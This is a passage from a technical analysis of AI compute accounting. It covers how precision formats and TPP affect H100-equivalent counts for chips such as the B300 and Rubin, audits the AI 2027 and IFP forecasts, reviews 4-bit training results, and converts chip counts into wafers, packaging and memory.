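If the auditor rates each chip in its fastest format, every step down in precision raises the count. TPP cancels the usual gain from lower precision, but it rises when designers speed up one format by more than the usual factor, because the rules use the highest value across formats. NVIDIA has done this twice. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, gives the rates for two Blackwell chips. Both perform 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but at 4 bits the newer B300 performs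 15,000 trillion and the B200 performs 10,000 trillion.

| Chip | H100e by dense 8-bit rate | H100e by TPP | Chip's 4-bit rate over the H100's 8-bit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| B300 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Rubin | 8.8 | 8.8 | 17.7 |

A company that replaced every B200 with a B300 would have 50% more compute measured by TPP but the same amount at 8 bits. Rubin's unusual jump is at higher precision, between 16 and 8 bits, where the speed rises 4.4-fold instead of doubling. As a result, Rubin's gain over the B200 is 3.5-fold by both TPP and the 8-bit rate, but only 1.6-fold at 16 bits.

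### AI 2027's projection for Rubin

Dean projected in April 2025 that Rubin would reach 6 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits, 2.4 times the B200's 2.5. He expected the gain to come from 1.2 times as much silicon, a factor of 1.7 from TSMC's move to a finer manufacturing process, and a factor of 1.1 from other improvements. (Those factors multiply to 2.24, which would give 5.6 petaFLOP/s, so the forecast includes some generous rounding.)

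Rubin arrived at 4 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits, so the projected 6 petaFLOP/s was 50% too high. But in TPP, the unit the forecast uses, the projection was about 31% too low. The projected rate gives a TPP of 96,000, or about 6 H100e, while the real chip has 140,000, or 8.8 H100e.

Both verdicts are correct, but they apply to different parts of the forecast. The TPP comparison is the right one for the H100e totals. Dean's 60 million H100e for 2027 would take 10 million Rubins at the projected rate, 6.8 million at the real TPP, and 14.8 million if an auditor counts at 16 bits. For the same H100e total, the 16-bit count implies 2.2 times as many chips as the TPP count, and 2.2 times the demand for wafers, packaging and memory.

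However, Dean's totals for training runs are in 16-bit FLOP, so the shortfall at 16 bits matters there. Converting H100e to 16-bit FLOP/s at about 10^15 each works for H100s and B200s but not for Rubins. A million Rubins count as 8.8 million H100e by TPP, which converts to about 8.8 × 10^21 FLOP/s, but their real 16-bit rate is 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. A scenario that fills its stock with Rubins and keeps the old conversion therefore overstates its 16-bit training compute by a factor of 2.2.

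The choice of number format also affects the trend behind the forecast. Dean assumed that computing power per square millimetre improves 1.35-fold a year. If Rubin has 2.4 times the H100's silicon area, as he expected, the gain over three years is 1.19-fold a year measured at 16 bits and 1.54-fold a year measured by TPP. The first figure could make his assumption look too high, and the second could make it look too low.

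### A US lead of 21 times or 49 times

IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (October 2025) estimated that US companies would get 31 times as much AI compute as Chinese companies from chips made in 2026 if the US allowed no exports to China and nobody smuggled any chips. In December, IFP put the figure for the same case at 21 to 49 times. Its chip production forecasts had not changed between the two reports, and the difference came from the number format.

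The October figure is easy to rebuild. IFP expected US designers to produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents, three quarters of which would go to US buyers, and China to produce 167,000:

0.75 × 6.89 million ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31

IFP converted chips using TPP, which for a B300 is based on its 4-bit speed (15,000 × 4 = 60,000). At 8 bits, the same chip scores 5,000 × 8 = 40,000, a third less. Huawei's chips have no format below 8 bits, so the Chinese side doesn't change. Reducing only the US side by a third lowers 31 to 21, IFP's lower figure.

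For the higher figure, IFP assumed that 70% of the US compute could make use of 4-bit arithmetic. That is NVIDIA's whole 63% share plus 7% for Google's TPUs, which IFP took to support 4-bit integers for inference but not for training. A B300 is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so each unit of that 70% counts three times:

0.70 × 3 + 0.30 × 1 = 2.4

Multiplying 21 by 2.4 gives about 50, which matches the published 49 after rounding. The gap between the two figures therefore depends on the 70% share and the threefold speed-up. That speed-up is specific to the B300. On a B200 or a Rubin, 4-bit arithmetic is only twice as fast as 8-bit, so the multiplier would be 1.7.

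IFP thinks the true lead is between 21 and 49 times, because developers will use 4-bit arithmetic for part of their work. The difference may not change anybody's mind about policy when the lead is this large, but it could if the US sold H200s to China without limit. IFP's range for the lead is then 1.3 to 4.0 times at 8 bits and 2.1 to 6.7 times with 4-bit arithmetic, so in the scenario most favourable to China the US has either a third more compute or twice as much. IFP attaches the 4-bit assumption to the lower range, evidently by mistake, since counting 4-bit speed enlarges the lead. It enlarges the lead by a smaller factor here because China would also hold some smuggled Blackwells, which also run faster at 4 bits.

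IFP's estimate of the chips installed at the end of 2025 shows the same effect without forecasting. It includes 3.1 million Blackwells, 3.56 million H100-class chips and 1.46 million H20s. The older Hopper chips make up 35% of that compute at 8 bits, 31% by TPP, and 18% if Blackwells are counted at their 4-bit rate.

### How quickly new formats spread

Counting a chip's performance at 4 bits makes sense only if developers use 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) found that FP16 and BF16 each gained early users in training in the first two years, reached half of new models by around the third, and became the default within five. On that pattern, 8-bit training would be standard by about 2028. If adoption of 4-bit training began in 2025, when Blackwell chips came into wide use, half of new models would use it by about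 2028 and most by 2030.

That extrapolation is based on two past cycles and on the models whose developers disclosed a format. Epoch AI started with 837 notable models from 2008 to 2025 and could identify the format for 272. It used a language model to read technical reports and code. A check against 194 hand-labelled cases found 8 errors, which is accurate enough for a trend. The missing models are a bigger problem, because many of the best-known recent ones were released with few technical details.

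Epoch AI also counts each model once, whereas a stock in H100e measures compute. Early adopters of new formats tended to be models near the top tenth by training compute, so formats probably spread through the world's compute faster than through its list of models. This would explain how Epoch AI can expect 8-bit training to become standard in 2028 and still use 8-bit rates for its chip database, on the grounds that major labs already train that way.

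IFP reported in December 2025 that no flagship model was known to have used 4-bit training. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS came closest, but it mixed 4-bit numbers with longer ones, so the chip's 8-bit units had to do the arithmetic. A model labelled 4-bit may therefore not have run at the chip's 4-bit rate.

### Experiments on 4-bit training

In both NVFP4 and MXFP4, each 4-bit number has one bit for the sign and three for the size, so the only available sizes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To cover the range of values in a real network, NVFP4 gives every block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, which raises storage to 4.5 bits per number. MXFP4, the open standard, shares a scale factor across 32 numbers and requires it to be a power of two.

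Training is harder than inference at low precision because it depends on many tiny corrections to the parameters, called gradients. Ordinary rounding turns many of them into zero, and the error accumulates. The usual remedy is stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with odds set by the distance to each neighboring value. If the nearest available values are 1 and 1.5, then 1.1 becomes 1 in 80% of cases and 1.5 in the rest, which averages to 1.1.

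In 2025, NVIDIA's *NVFP4 Trains with Precision of 16-Bit and Speed and Efficiency of 4-Bit* still described training in NVFP4 as "in the research phase". Its main evidence was a run, described in full in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), in which a model trained at 4 bits closely tracked the same model trained at 8 bits but fell slightly behind late in training.

NVIDIA later used 4-bit training for much larger models, with 120 billion parameters in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and then 550 billion in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). To test the format on Ultra without a full 16-bit training run, NVIDIA copied the model at three points, trained each copy at 16 bits for another 74 billion tokens (pieces of text), and compared the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The 16-bit copies' loss was at most 0.34% lower, averaged over the last 5 billion tokens.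 Training later became unstable, but a 16-bit copy failed in the same way, so the number format probably wasn't the cause.

Three papers from the autumn of 2026 compare 4-bit and 16-bit training from scratch. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combines the best parts of earlier recipes and tests the result on two models. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) measures speed and loss together. In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the chip designer AMD, GPT-OSS-20B needed 5% more steps at 4 bits than at 16 bits to reach a target loss.

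| Source | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss of the 4-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | Close to 8-bit |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion, 55 billion active per token | 20 trillion | Under 0.4% above 16-bit, from short copies |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Under 1.2% above 16-bit |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | Under 0.81% above 16-bit |
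| Hu | 8 billion | 160 billion | 0.87% to 2.11% above 16-bit |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 billion | About 2 billion | 0.2% above 16-bit |

AMD's result deserves the least weight, although its gap is the smallest. Its run covered only about 2 billion tokens, and Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes doesn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens and that weaker recipes often lead at first. AMD also simulated the 4-bit arithmetic on 16-bit hardware, so its paper provides no evidence about speed.

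The successful 4-bit training runs here kept part of the model in higher precision. In Agrusa and colleagues' test, the 8-billion-parameter model broke down after 300 billion tokens when every layer used 4 bits, but trained stably when the last 15% of layers used 16 bits. Nemotron 3 Ultra also kept its last 15% of layers in higher precision, along with several other components.

Measured speed gains are also much smaller than the peak rates suggest. NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on B200s 1.59 times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, although the chip's peak rate is four times as high at 4 bits. Training at 8 bits was 1.33 times as fast as at 16, so going from 8 bits to 4 made training about 20% faster, while the peak rate doubled. Hu shows that better software can close part of the gap, but with higher loss. His most accurate recipe ran 1.44 times as fast as 16-bit training with a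 loss 0.87% higher, and another ran almost twice as fast with a loss 2.11% higher.

Some of the benefit of 4-bit formats doesn't require chips with 4-bit units. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) reports training a 671-billion-parameter model 12.5% faster than with 8-bit methods by storing and sending intermediate results in 4 bits on Hopper chips, which can't calculate in that format. The speedup didn't change the chips' H100e rating.

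The case for 4 bits is stronger for inference. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares a released 4-bit model with its 16-bit original on 13 measures. The 4-bit version did worse on seven, better on four and the same on two, and its average score was 0.15 points lower. The largest loss was 2.4 points, on a test of computer terminal tasks. But the choice also depends on speed, and memory often limits serving speed more than arithmetic does. An H100 can also get much of the benefit of 4 bits by storing a model's parameters in 4 bits and calculating in 8.

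### What a mixture of formats is worth

Keeping a few layers at 16 bits sounds like a detail, but on Rubin it removes most of the advantage of 4-bit arithmetic. Because the slow operations take up more than their share of the time, the auditor has to average the times and not the rates:

effective rate = 1 ÷ (share at 16 bits ÷ 16-bit rate + share at 4 bits ÷ 4-bit rate)

If all layers need the same number of operations and 15% of them stay at 16 bits, Rubin's average rate is 1 ÷ (0.15 ÷ 4 + 0.85 ÷ 35), or about 16.2 petaFLOP/s. The 16-bit layers take 61% of the time, and the average is lower than Rubin's plain 8-bit rate of 17.5 petaFLOP/s.

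An 8-bit run that kept the same layers at 16 bits would also slow down, to 11.6 petaFLOP/s, so 4-bit training is still about 40% faster. The H100 can do the same job at about 1.72 petaFLOP/s, using 8-bit arithmetic in place of 4-bit. Rubin is therefore worth 9.4 H100e for the 4-bit run and 6.8 for the 8-bit run. Both figures are much closer to 8.8 than to the 17.7 calculated from the 4-bit peak.

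This result would change if developers learned to run the sensitive layers at 8 bits. Rubin's effective rate would then be about 30 petaFLOP/s, or 15 H100e. Agrusa and colleagues kept those layers at 16 bits throughout, so their experiments don't show whether 8 bits would be enough.

### Which format to use

The 16-bit format still suits long historical comparisons, because chips such as the A100 don't support FP8. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects the performance of the leading machine of 2030 in 16-bit FLOP/s. For a machine built from Rubins, dividing such a figure by the H100's 16-bit rate gives less than half as many H100-equivalents as Epoch AI's method would.

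A scenario about export controls needs to use TPP because the controls are written in it. Under a January 2026 rule from BIS, the US export-control agency, chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth can get case-by-case review for sale to China. The H200 is under the TPP limit, and Rubin is at almost seven times that. TPP also gives every chip one score, so there is no need to choose a number format.

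IFP objects that TPP treats operations in different formats as interchangeable, when many workloads can't use the shorter format. This is a good objection to the B300's rating, which depends wholly on 4-bit arithmetic. It doesn't apply to Rubin's rating, which is the same at 8 bits. *Back to Bits* (2025) argues that FLOP no longer allow fair comparisons, even when the format is stated. The US government has changed how it corrects for bit length several times since 1991, so anyone who uses TPP in a scenario should also state which version they mean.

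Matching the format to the workload is the most accurate approach, as the Rubin calculation shows, but it requires knowing what the chips will be used for and what share of the operations runs in each format. Scenarios seldom include this information, and an auditor who has to guess it will do better with a fixed unit.

Dense 8-bit rates are the best default. Major labs already train and serve models at 8 bits, the H100 supports the format, and the 8-bit figure for Rubin falls between those for the two training mixtures worked out above. However, these rates will undercount new chips if 4-bit training becomes normal. Based on the historical pattern, that would happen around 2028 or later, though NVIDIA's recent models suggest it could come sooner.

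The rule is to rate every chip in the stock, old and new, at its dense 8-bit speed and divide by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. If the 16-bit or TPP ratio is clearly different, it should appear alongside the 8-bit ratio. A chip's 4-bit speed should count only for a named workload, with the share of operations that actually run at 4 bits, and the H100 should be rated on the same workload in its own best format. Any gain from this should go on a separate line, so that readers don't mistake a change in number format for more chips.

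## Splitting a tenfold rise into its sources

An auditor who has converted every chip knows how large a compute stock is, but not how it grew. The split matters because more silicon requires more factory output, while a faster design on the same silicon may require none. It starts from an identity:

H100e = number of chips × silicon area per chip × 16-bit rate per unit of area × extra speed-up at 8 bits

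Each of the last three factors is a ratio to the H100. The extra speed-up is the chip's gain in speed from 16 bits to 8, divided by the H100's twofold gain. For most chips this ratio equals 1.

Multiplying the number of chips by the square millimetres of silicon per chip and the operations per second per square millimetre gives total operations per second, because the other units cancel. If factories make twice as many chips and each has twice the silicon, total computing power rises fourfold. If each square millimetre also becomes twice as fast, it rises eightfold.

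### Where Rubin's gain comes from

A Rubin is worth 8.8 H100e by its 8-bit rate. Its 16-bit rate is 4.0 times the H100's. Moving from 16 bits to 8 speeds up the Rubin 4.4-fold and the H100 twofold, which contributes the other factor of 2.2. The auditor needs the die areas to work out how much of the 4.0 comes from more silicon and how much from faster silicon.

The H100's die measures 814 mm². NVIDIA's specifications don't list an area for Rubin, but Rubin has two computing dies, and a standard lithography machine can print at most 858 mm² (26 by 33 mm) in one exposure. The two dies therefore total at most 1,716 mm², or 2.1 times the H100's area. Dean's projected factor of 2.4 is possible only if it includes other silicon in the package, such as separate communication dies.

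| Chip and assumed area | Area | 16-bit rate per unit of area | Extra speed-up at 8 bits | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200, twice the H100's area | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Rubin, twice the H100's area | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 8.8 |
| Rubin, two dies of the largest printable size | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 8.8 |
| Rubin, Dean's projected area | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 8.8 |

So Rubin's gain is roughly 2 × 2 × 2.2. Uncertainty about the area affects only the first two factors, because the 2.2 comes entirely from NVIDIA's published rates.

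The factor of 2.2 also helps explain why Rubin fell short of Dean's 16-bit projection. Dean expected the rate per unit of area to rise about 1.9-fold over the B200. If the two chips have the same area, it rose 1.6-fold at 16 bits and 3.5-fold at 8 bits. NVIDIA evidently devoted much of the improvement to low-precision arithmetic.

### Turning factors into shares

The share of Rubin's 7.8 additional H100e that came from low precision depends on the order in which the auditor applies the factors. If the 8-bit speed-up comes first, it raises the total from 1 to 2.2 H100e and accounts for 1.2 of the 7.8, or 15%. If it comes last, it raises the total from 4.0 to 8.8 and accounts for 4.8, or 61%.

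Logarithms remove the problem, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors:

share of a factor = log(factor) ÷ log(total growth)

By this formula, the low-precision speed-up accounts for 36% of Rubin's gain, regardless of the order in which the factors are counted. If Rubin has twice the H100's area, extra silicon and faster 16-bit arithmetic each account for about 32%. By contrast, about three quarters of the B200's gain over the H100 came from doubling the silicon.

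For a tenfold rise, each factor's share is its base-10 logarithm, so a doubling always accounts for about 30% of the rise and a fivefold gain for about 70%. These are shares of growth, not of hardware, so a doubling in the number of chips doesn't mean that 30% of the final stock consists of additional chips.

### AI 2027's thirtyfold rise in production

Dean projects that annual production will rise 30-fold, from 2 million H100e in 2023 to 60 million in 2027. The silicon area produced rises 8.3-fold, and performance per unit of area rises 3.6-fold. On a log scale, more silicon accounts for 62% of the increase and better silicon for 38%.

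| Year | Silicon made, H100-sized areas | Performance per unit of area (H100 = 1) | H100e made | Growth in H100e made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 million | 0.66 | 2 million | |
| 2024 | 5.5 million | 0.9 | 5 million | 2.5-fold |
| 2025 | 9 million | 1.22 | 11 million | 2.2-fold |
| 2026 | 16 million | 1.64 | 25 million | 2.3-fold |
| 2027 | 25 million | 2.4 | 60 million | 2.4-fold |

In every row, area times performance per unit of area should equal the H100e figure. It does, to within rounding, except in 2026, where the product is 26 million instead of 25 million. The performance column uses TPP, so it combines the last two factors of the identity and already includes any gain from low-precision arithmetic.

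About a third of the 3.6-fold improvement comes from the average chip catching up with the H100. The average chip made in 2023 had 0.66 times the H100's performance density, because factories were still making older and weaker designs. Making only H100s would have raised the average 1.5-fold without any new technology. The remaining factor of 2.4 has to come from chips better than the H100.

A small part of the forecast also depends on events in the scenario itself. Dean's usual improvement of 1.35-fold a year would bring chips in 2027 to 2.2 times the H100's density. He raises this to 2.4 because he expects AI companies to automate some chip design and produce a wave of specialised inference chips. Without that increase, 2027 production would be 55 million H100e, so a reader who doubts the automation has reason to remove only 5 million.

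We can split the rise further by converting silicon area into a number of packages. If each package in 2023 had an H100's silicon area and each package in 2027 is a Rubin of the size Dean projects, the number of packages rises 3.5-fold, from 3 million to 10.4 million. The 30-fold rise is then the product of a 3.5-fold rise in packages, a 2.4-fold rise in silicon area per package and a 3.6-fold rise in performance per unit area.

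The forecast's headline figure is a tenfold rise in the stock between March 2025 and December 2027. Dean attributes it to chip production growing 1.65-fold a year and chip efficiency growing 1.35-fold a year. Split in those proportions, a tenfold rise comes from about 4.2 times as much silicon and 2.4 times the performance per unit of area.

This is only approximate, because a stock includes old chips, so its average efficiency lags behind that of new ones. In Dean's table, the chips made from 2024 to 2027 average 1.8 times the H100's density, while those made in the last year reach 2.4. All these chips together have the area of 55.5 million H100s and amount to 101 million H100e. Multiplying the whole area by 2.4 would give 133 million, about a third too many.

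### When the mix of chips changes

The identity describes one kind of chip, and a real stock contains dozens. It still works for a mixture if the average density is the total rate divided by the total area. Suppose a company owns one H100 and one chip with twice the area and twice the rate per unit of area. Together they are worth 5 H100e. Relative to an H100, their average area is 1.5 and their average density is 5/3, which gives 2 × 1.5 × 5/3 = 5. Using the plain average of the two densities, 1.5, would give only 4.5, because it doesn't account for the larger chip having more of the silicon.

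The average chip can therefore become more powerful even when no individual model has changed. Epoch AI's *ai chip production*, a table of quarterly estimates from January 2026, shows this for Google's TPUs. Between the first and fourth quarters of 2024, shipments rose 1.2-fold, from about 500,000 to 609,000, but their total computing power rose 2.3-fold, from 121,000 to 283,000 H100e. The average TPU shipped became 1.9 times as powerful.

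Two changes in the mix caused this. Google bought fewer of its v5e chips, worth 0.20 H100e each, and more of the v5p, worth 0.46. That shift alone would have raised the average by about 16%. The rest of the increase came from the v6e, worth 0.93, which went from none of the shipments in the first quarter to 28% in the fourth.

NVIDIA's average performance per chip moved in the other direction, falling by 9% from the third quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2024. Its AI chip shipments rose 2.7-fold, but their total computing power rose only 2.4-fold, because a quarter of the later chips were H20s, the weakened model for China, at 0.15 H100e each. In logarithmic shares, chip numbers accounted for about 110% of the growth in computing power and performance per chip for about minus 10%. The shares fall outside the range from 0 to 100% because one factor shrank.

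The same split works for Broadcom's TPU shipments. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second quarter, and that their total computing power was twice as high. The larger number of chips accounts for about 72% of the growth, and more powerful chips account for the other 28%, with the average TPU going from about 2.1 to 2.5 H100e.

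Epoch AI rates Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, at about 2.3 H100e. The earlier average is below that, so the second-quarter shipments must have included older models. The later average is above it, which suggests that Broadcom had begun to ship something newer, although the figures are rounded and a count of 870,000 chips instead of 800,000 would remove the difference. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* supports the inference, since in it chief executive Hock Tan describes high-volume shipments of Ironwood and the start of the next-generation v8i.

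These splits are less certain than their percentages make them look. For TPUs, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales relies on a model of what the chips cost and on estimates of Broadcom's profit margin. The result also depends on which TPU versions the revenue paid for. At the prices in the January table, $1 billion buys about 370,000 v5e chips or 246,000 v6e chips. Moving that revenue from v5e to v6e cuts the chip count by a third and triples the computing power.

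One revision in Epoch AI's *Changelog* raised the estimated computing power of TPUs by 36% but the number of units by only about 5%, because the assumed mix of chips had changed. An auditor who took the earlier quarter from the old version and the later quarter from the new one would mistake the revision for a 30% increase in the power of the average TPU.

Rubin will be the next large change in the mix. NVIDIA had started shipping it by autumn 2026 but, according to Epoch AI, had recognised no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. Suppose NVIDIA ships a million Blackwell packages in one quarter and a million packages in the next, a fifth of them Rubin. The computing power shipped rises about 50%, from 2.5 million to about 3.8 million H100e, although the number of packages is the same.

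### Growth to 2025 and since

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives the longest record of such a split, from 2019 to March 2025. The study fitted trends to 57 machines that were among the world's ten most powerful when they started operating. Their 16-bit performance grew 2.5-fold a year, with the number of chips and the performance per chip each growing 1.6-fold.

Comparing the two ends of the record also gives an almost equal split between chip count and speed per chip. Summit, the leader in 2019, had 27,648 NVIDIA V100 chips. xAI's Colossus, the leader in March 2025, had 200,000 H100s and H200s and over 50 times the performance. It had 7.2 times as many chips, so each was about 7 times as fast.

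The number format changes the split much more than it changes the total:

| Rate used for the ranking | Performance, growth per year | Number of chips | Performance per chip | Share from more chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.54 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 50% |
| 8-bit (from July 2021) | 2.60 | 1.69 | 1.54 | 55% |
| Each chip's fastest of 32, 16 and 8 bits | 2.55 | 1.46 | 1.77 | 40% |

When each chip is rated in its fastest format, every move to fewer bits counts as a performance gain, so performance per chip grows faster. The number of chips grows more slowly in that row because the ranking also changes, which puts a different set of machines in the top ten. These shifts are in the direction the identity predicts, but the exact shares are uncertain because the 90% intervals for chip numbers overlap (1.45 to 1.78 at 16 bits, against 1.29 to 1.64 in the last row).

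These figures are a poor guide to world production. A company can build a larger machine by moving a bigger share of existing output to one site, so the number of chips in the leading machines can grow faster than world production. Leading machines also use the best chips. Their performance per chip grew 1.6-fold a year, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the general trend for AI chips at 1.38-fold in the same 16-bit format. The split was different among company-owned machines, where the number of chips grew 1.82-fold a year and performance per chip grew 1.50-fold.

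For production, the relevant figure is the total computing power of AI chips sold in a quarter. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that this had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023, when the H100 arrived and ChatGPT set off a rush to buy it. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant, and Epoch AI notes that a lull between chip generations could explain it.

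Epoch AI's older estimate of 3.3-fold a year covered the total capacity accumulated since 2022, so it included the surge of 2023. Extending 3.3-fold growth for two years instead of 2.5-fold gives a forecast 74% higher. Dean's production forecast, which grows 2.2-fold to 2.4-fold a year after 2024, is slightly below the recent rate.

The growth rate for chips sold happens to match the 2.5-fold growth of the leading supercomputers. But the first is measured at 8 bits across all chips sold and the second at 16 bits across a few large machines, so the split into 1.6 and 1.6 doesn't carry over from one to the other.

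### Applying a chip improvement twice

A growth rate in H100e already includes better chips, so multiplying it by hardware improvement counts that improvement twice and makes the forecast too high. For example, someone who projects 2.5-fold annual growth and then multiplies by 1.35 for better hardware gets 3.4-fold annual growth, and after three years the forecast is about 2.5 times too high (1.35³).

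Double counting is harder to see when one factor already includes part of another. Dean projected that a Rubin would be worth 6 H100e and have 2.4 times the H100's silicon area. Multiplying the 25 million H100-sized areas of silicon for 2027 by 6 gives 150 million H100e, but the forecast is 60 million. The product counts the Rubin's larger area twice, once in the 6 and once in the 25 million. Dean avoids this by dividing 6 by 2.4, which leaves a 2.5-fold gain per unit of area.

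The same mistake can happen with number formats. Rubin's 8.8 H100e already compares the two chips in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as 16-bit on the H100 too, so doubling the figure to account for 8-bit speed would be wrong.

You can check for a double count by dividing the H100e by the number of packages. The mistaken 150 million H100e would require about 10.4 million packages to average 14 H100e each, more than twice what Dean projected for the year's best mainstream chip.

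### Reading H100e growth as factory growth

The opposite mistake is to assume that every gain in H100e requires more silicon. AI 2027's production rises 30-fold from 2023 to 2027, but performance per unit of area improves 3.6-fold, so the silicon needed rises only 8.3-fold, from 3 million H100-sized areas to 25 million. Multiplying the 3 million by 30 would give 90 million, which overstates the demand for silicon 3.6-fold. Dean estimates that AI chips took up at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023. An 8.3-fold rise in silicon would bring that to at most 25% of the 2023 capacity, while a 30-fold rise could bring it to 90%.

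Scaling the wafer supply with the number of packages instead gives an underestimate. In the forecast, packages rise only about 3.5-fold while silicon rises 8.3-fold, so the estimate would be less than half of what the chips need. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip components avoids both mistakes by working from the number of units of each chip model rather than H100e.

Factory capacity may have to grow even faster than silicon area. Dean assumes that raw capacity for advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory doubles every year, but that output grows only 1.65-fold a year, because harder processes lower yields and force manufacturers to change their production lines. At those rates, capacity would have to grow eightfold over three years to deliver 4.5 times the output.

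## Converting chips into wafers, packaging and memory

A new AI chip can need more of one input, such as memory, and less of another, such as logic wafers, so chip counts alone don't show which input limits production. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* presents a model that converts a number of chips into all three. With the number of dies per chip written out, its formulas are:

logic wafers = chips × dies per chip ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

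CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

gigabytes of HBM = chips × gigabytes per chip ÷ packaging yield

Yield is the share of units that work at the end of a production step. Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because TSMC can't recover the dies and memory from a package that fails.

### Where the parameters come from

A logic wafer is 300 mm across, and Epoch AI treats the outer 3 mm as unusable, which leaves a circle 294 mm wide. Rectangular dies don't fill a circle, so dividing its area by the area of a die gives too many. A common approximation subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge:

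dies per wafer ≈ π × (d ÷ 2)² ÷ A − π × d ÷ √(2A)

Here d is the usable diameter and A is the area of one die. For the H100's 814 mm² die, the result is 83.4 − 22.9 = 60.5, or 60 whole dies.

Die yield is harder to establish, because TSMC and its customers don't publish it. Epoch AI estimates it at 50–85% on advanced processes, with larger dies at the lower end. For the B200's two dies of about 800 mm² each, it uses a range of 40–70%, with 60% most likely. The H100's die is almost the same size and is made on a closely related process, so 60% is a reasonable guess for it too.

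The number of packages per CoWoS wafer depends on the size of the interposer. Epoch AI estimates that size from the combined area of the dies and HBM stacks, counting 11 by 11 mm per stack, then calculates how many interposers fit on a wafer. The H100 has one die and six memory positions, one of which holds blank silicon that only supports the package (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023, *AI Capacity Constraints*). The die and all six positions cover 1,540 mm².

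The interposer also needs room for gaps, which add roughly 10% on Blackwell. Notebookcheck puts Blackwell's package at 3.3 times the reticle limit (858 mm², the maximum for one exposure), or about 2,830 mm², while its two dies and eight memory stacks cover about 2,570 mm². With the same allowance, the H100's interposer would be about 1,700 mm². A wafer holds 32 rectangles of that area (34 by 50 mm) in eight straight rows, and saw cuts probably reduce this to about 30.

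Packaging yield depends on the type of interposer. The H100 uses CoWoS-S, whose interposer is a single piece of silicon only 100 microns thick. Patel and colleagues warn that it can crack as it gets larger, so the biggest packages use CoWoS-L, which embeds small silicon bridges in a layer of other material. Epoch AI models CoWoS-S yields at 95–99%. CoWoS-L yields started lower, and Epoch AI uses 65–95% for the B200. These ranges may be too cautious for current production, since *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) gives a higher figure for May 2026.

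### One million H100s

With a die yield of 60% and a packaging yield of 97%, one million H100s need:

logic wafers = 1,000,000 × 1 ÷ (60 × 0.60 × 0.97) ≈ 28,600

CoWoS wafers = 1,000,000 ÷ (30 × 0.97) ≈ 34,400

HBM = 1,000,000 × 80 GB ÷ 0.97 ≈ 82.5 million GB

The H100 needs more CoWoS wafers than logic wafers because its interposer is about twice the size of its die. The memory figure is the most reliable of the three, since NVIDIA publishes the memory capacity and only the packaging yield is uncertain. The logic figure is the least reliable, because it falls from about 34,000 wafers to about 20,000 as the assumed die yield rises from 50% to 85%.

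Auditors can make two further errors with two-die chips. Counting only one die per chip halves the estimate of logic wafers. It is also wrong to square the die yield on the grounds that both dies have to work, because TSMC tests dies before packaging them and a faulty one doesn't spoil its partner. At a 60% yield, squaring gives 36%, which overstates the wafers needed by two thirds.

### Five NVIDIA chips compared

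The packages per wafer below are estimates, calculated the same way as the H100's. Rubin's is the least certain because it relies on Notebookcheck's figure of four times the reticle limit.

| Chip | TSMC process | Computing dies | Packages per CoWoS wafer (estimate) | HBM | H100e at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 4N | 1 × 814 mm² | 30 | 80 GB | 1.0 |
| H200 | 4N | 1 × 814 mm² | 30 | 141 GB | 1.0 |
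| B200 | 4NP | 2 × about 800 mm² | 16 | 192 GB | 2.5 |
| B300 | 4NP | 2 × about 800 mm² | 16 | 288 GB | 2.5 |
| Rubin | N3P | 2 × up to 858 mm² | 13 | 288 GB | 8.8 |

The 4N and 4NP processes belong to TSMC's 5-nanometre family, and N3P is a 3-nanometre process. According to *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* (Patel, Xie and Tseng, 2024), Blackwell stayed on the older family because of problems with TSMC's first 3-nanometre process, so NVIDIA had to use twice as much silicon to get a faster chip. HotHardware's *Here's NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin AI Superchip* confirms that Rubin has two reticle-sized dies and 288 GB of the newer HBM4 memory.

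The next table shows each chip's inputs per H100e. All the figures are estimates, based on an assumed die yield of 60% for every chip and an assumed packaging yield of 97% for the H100 and H200 and 90% for the others.

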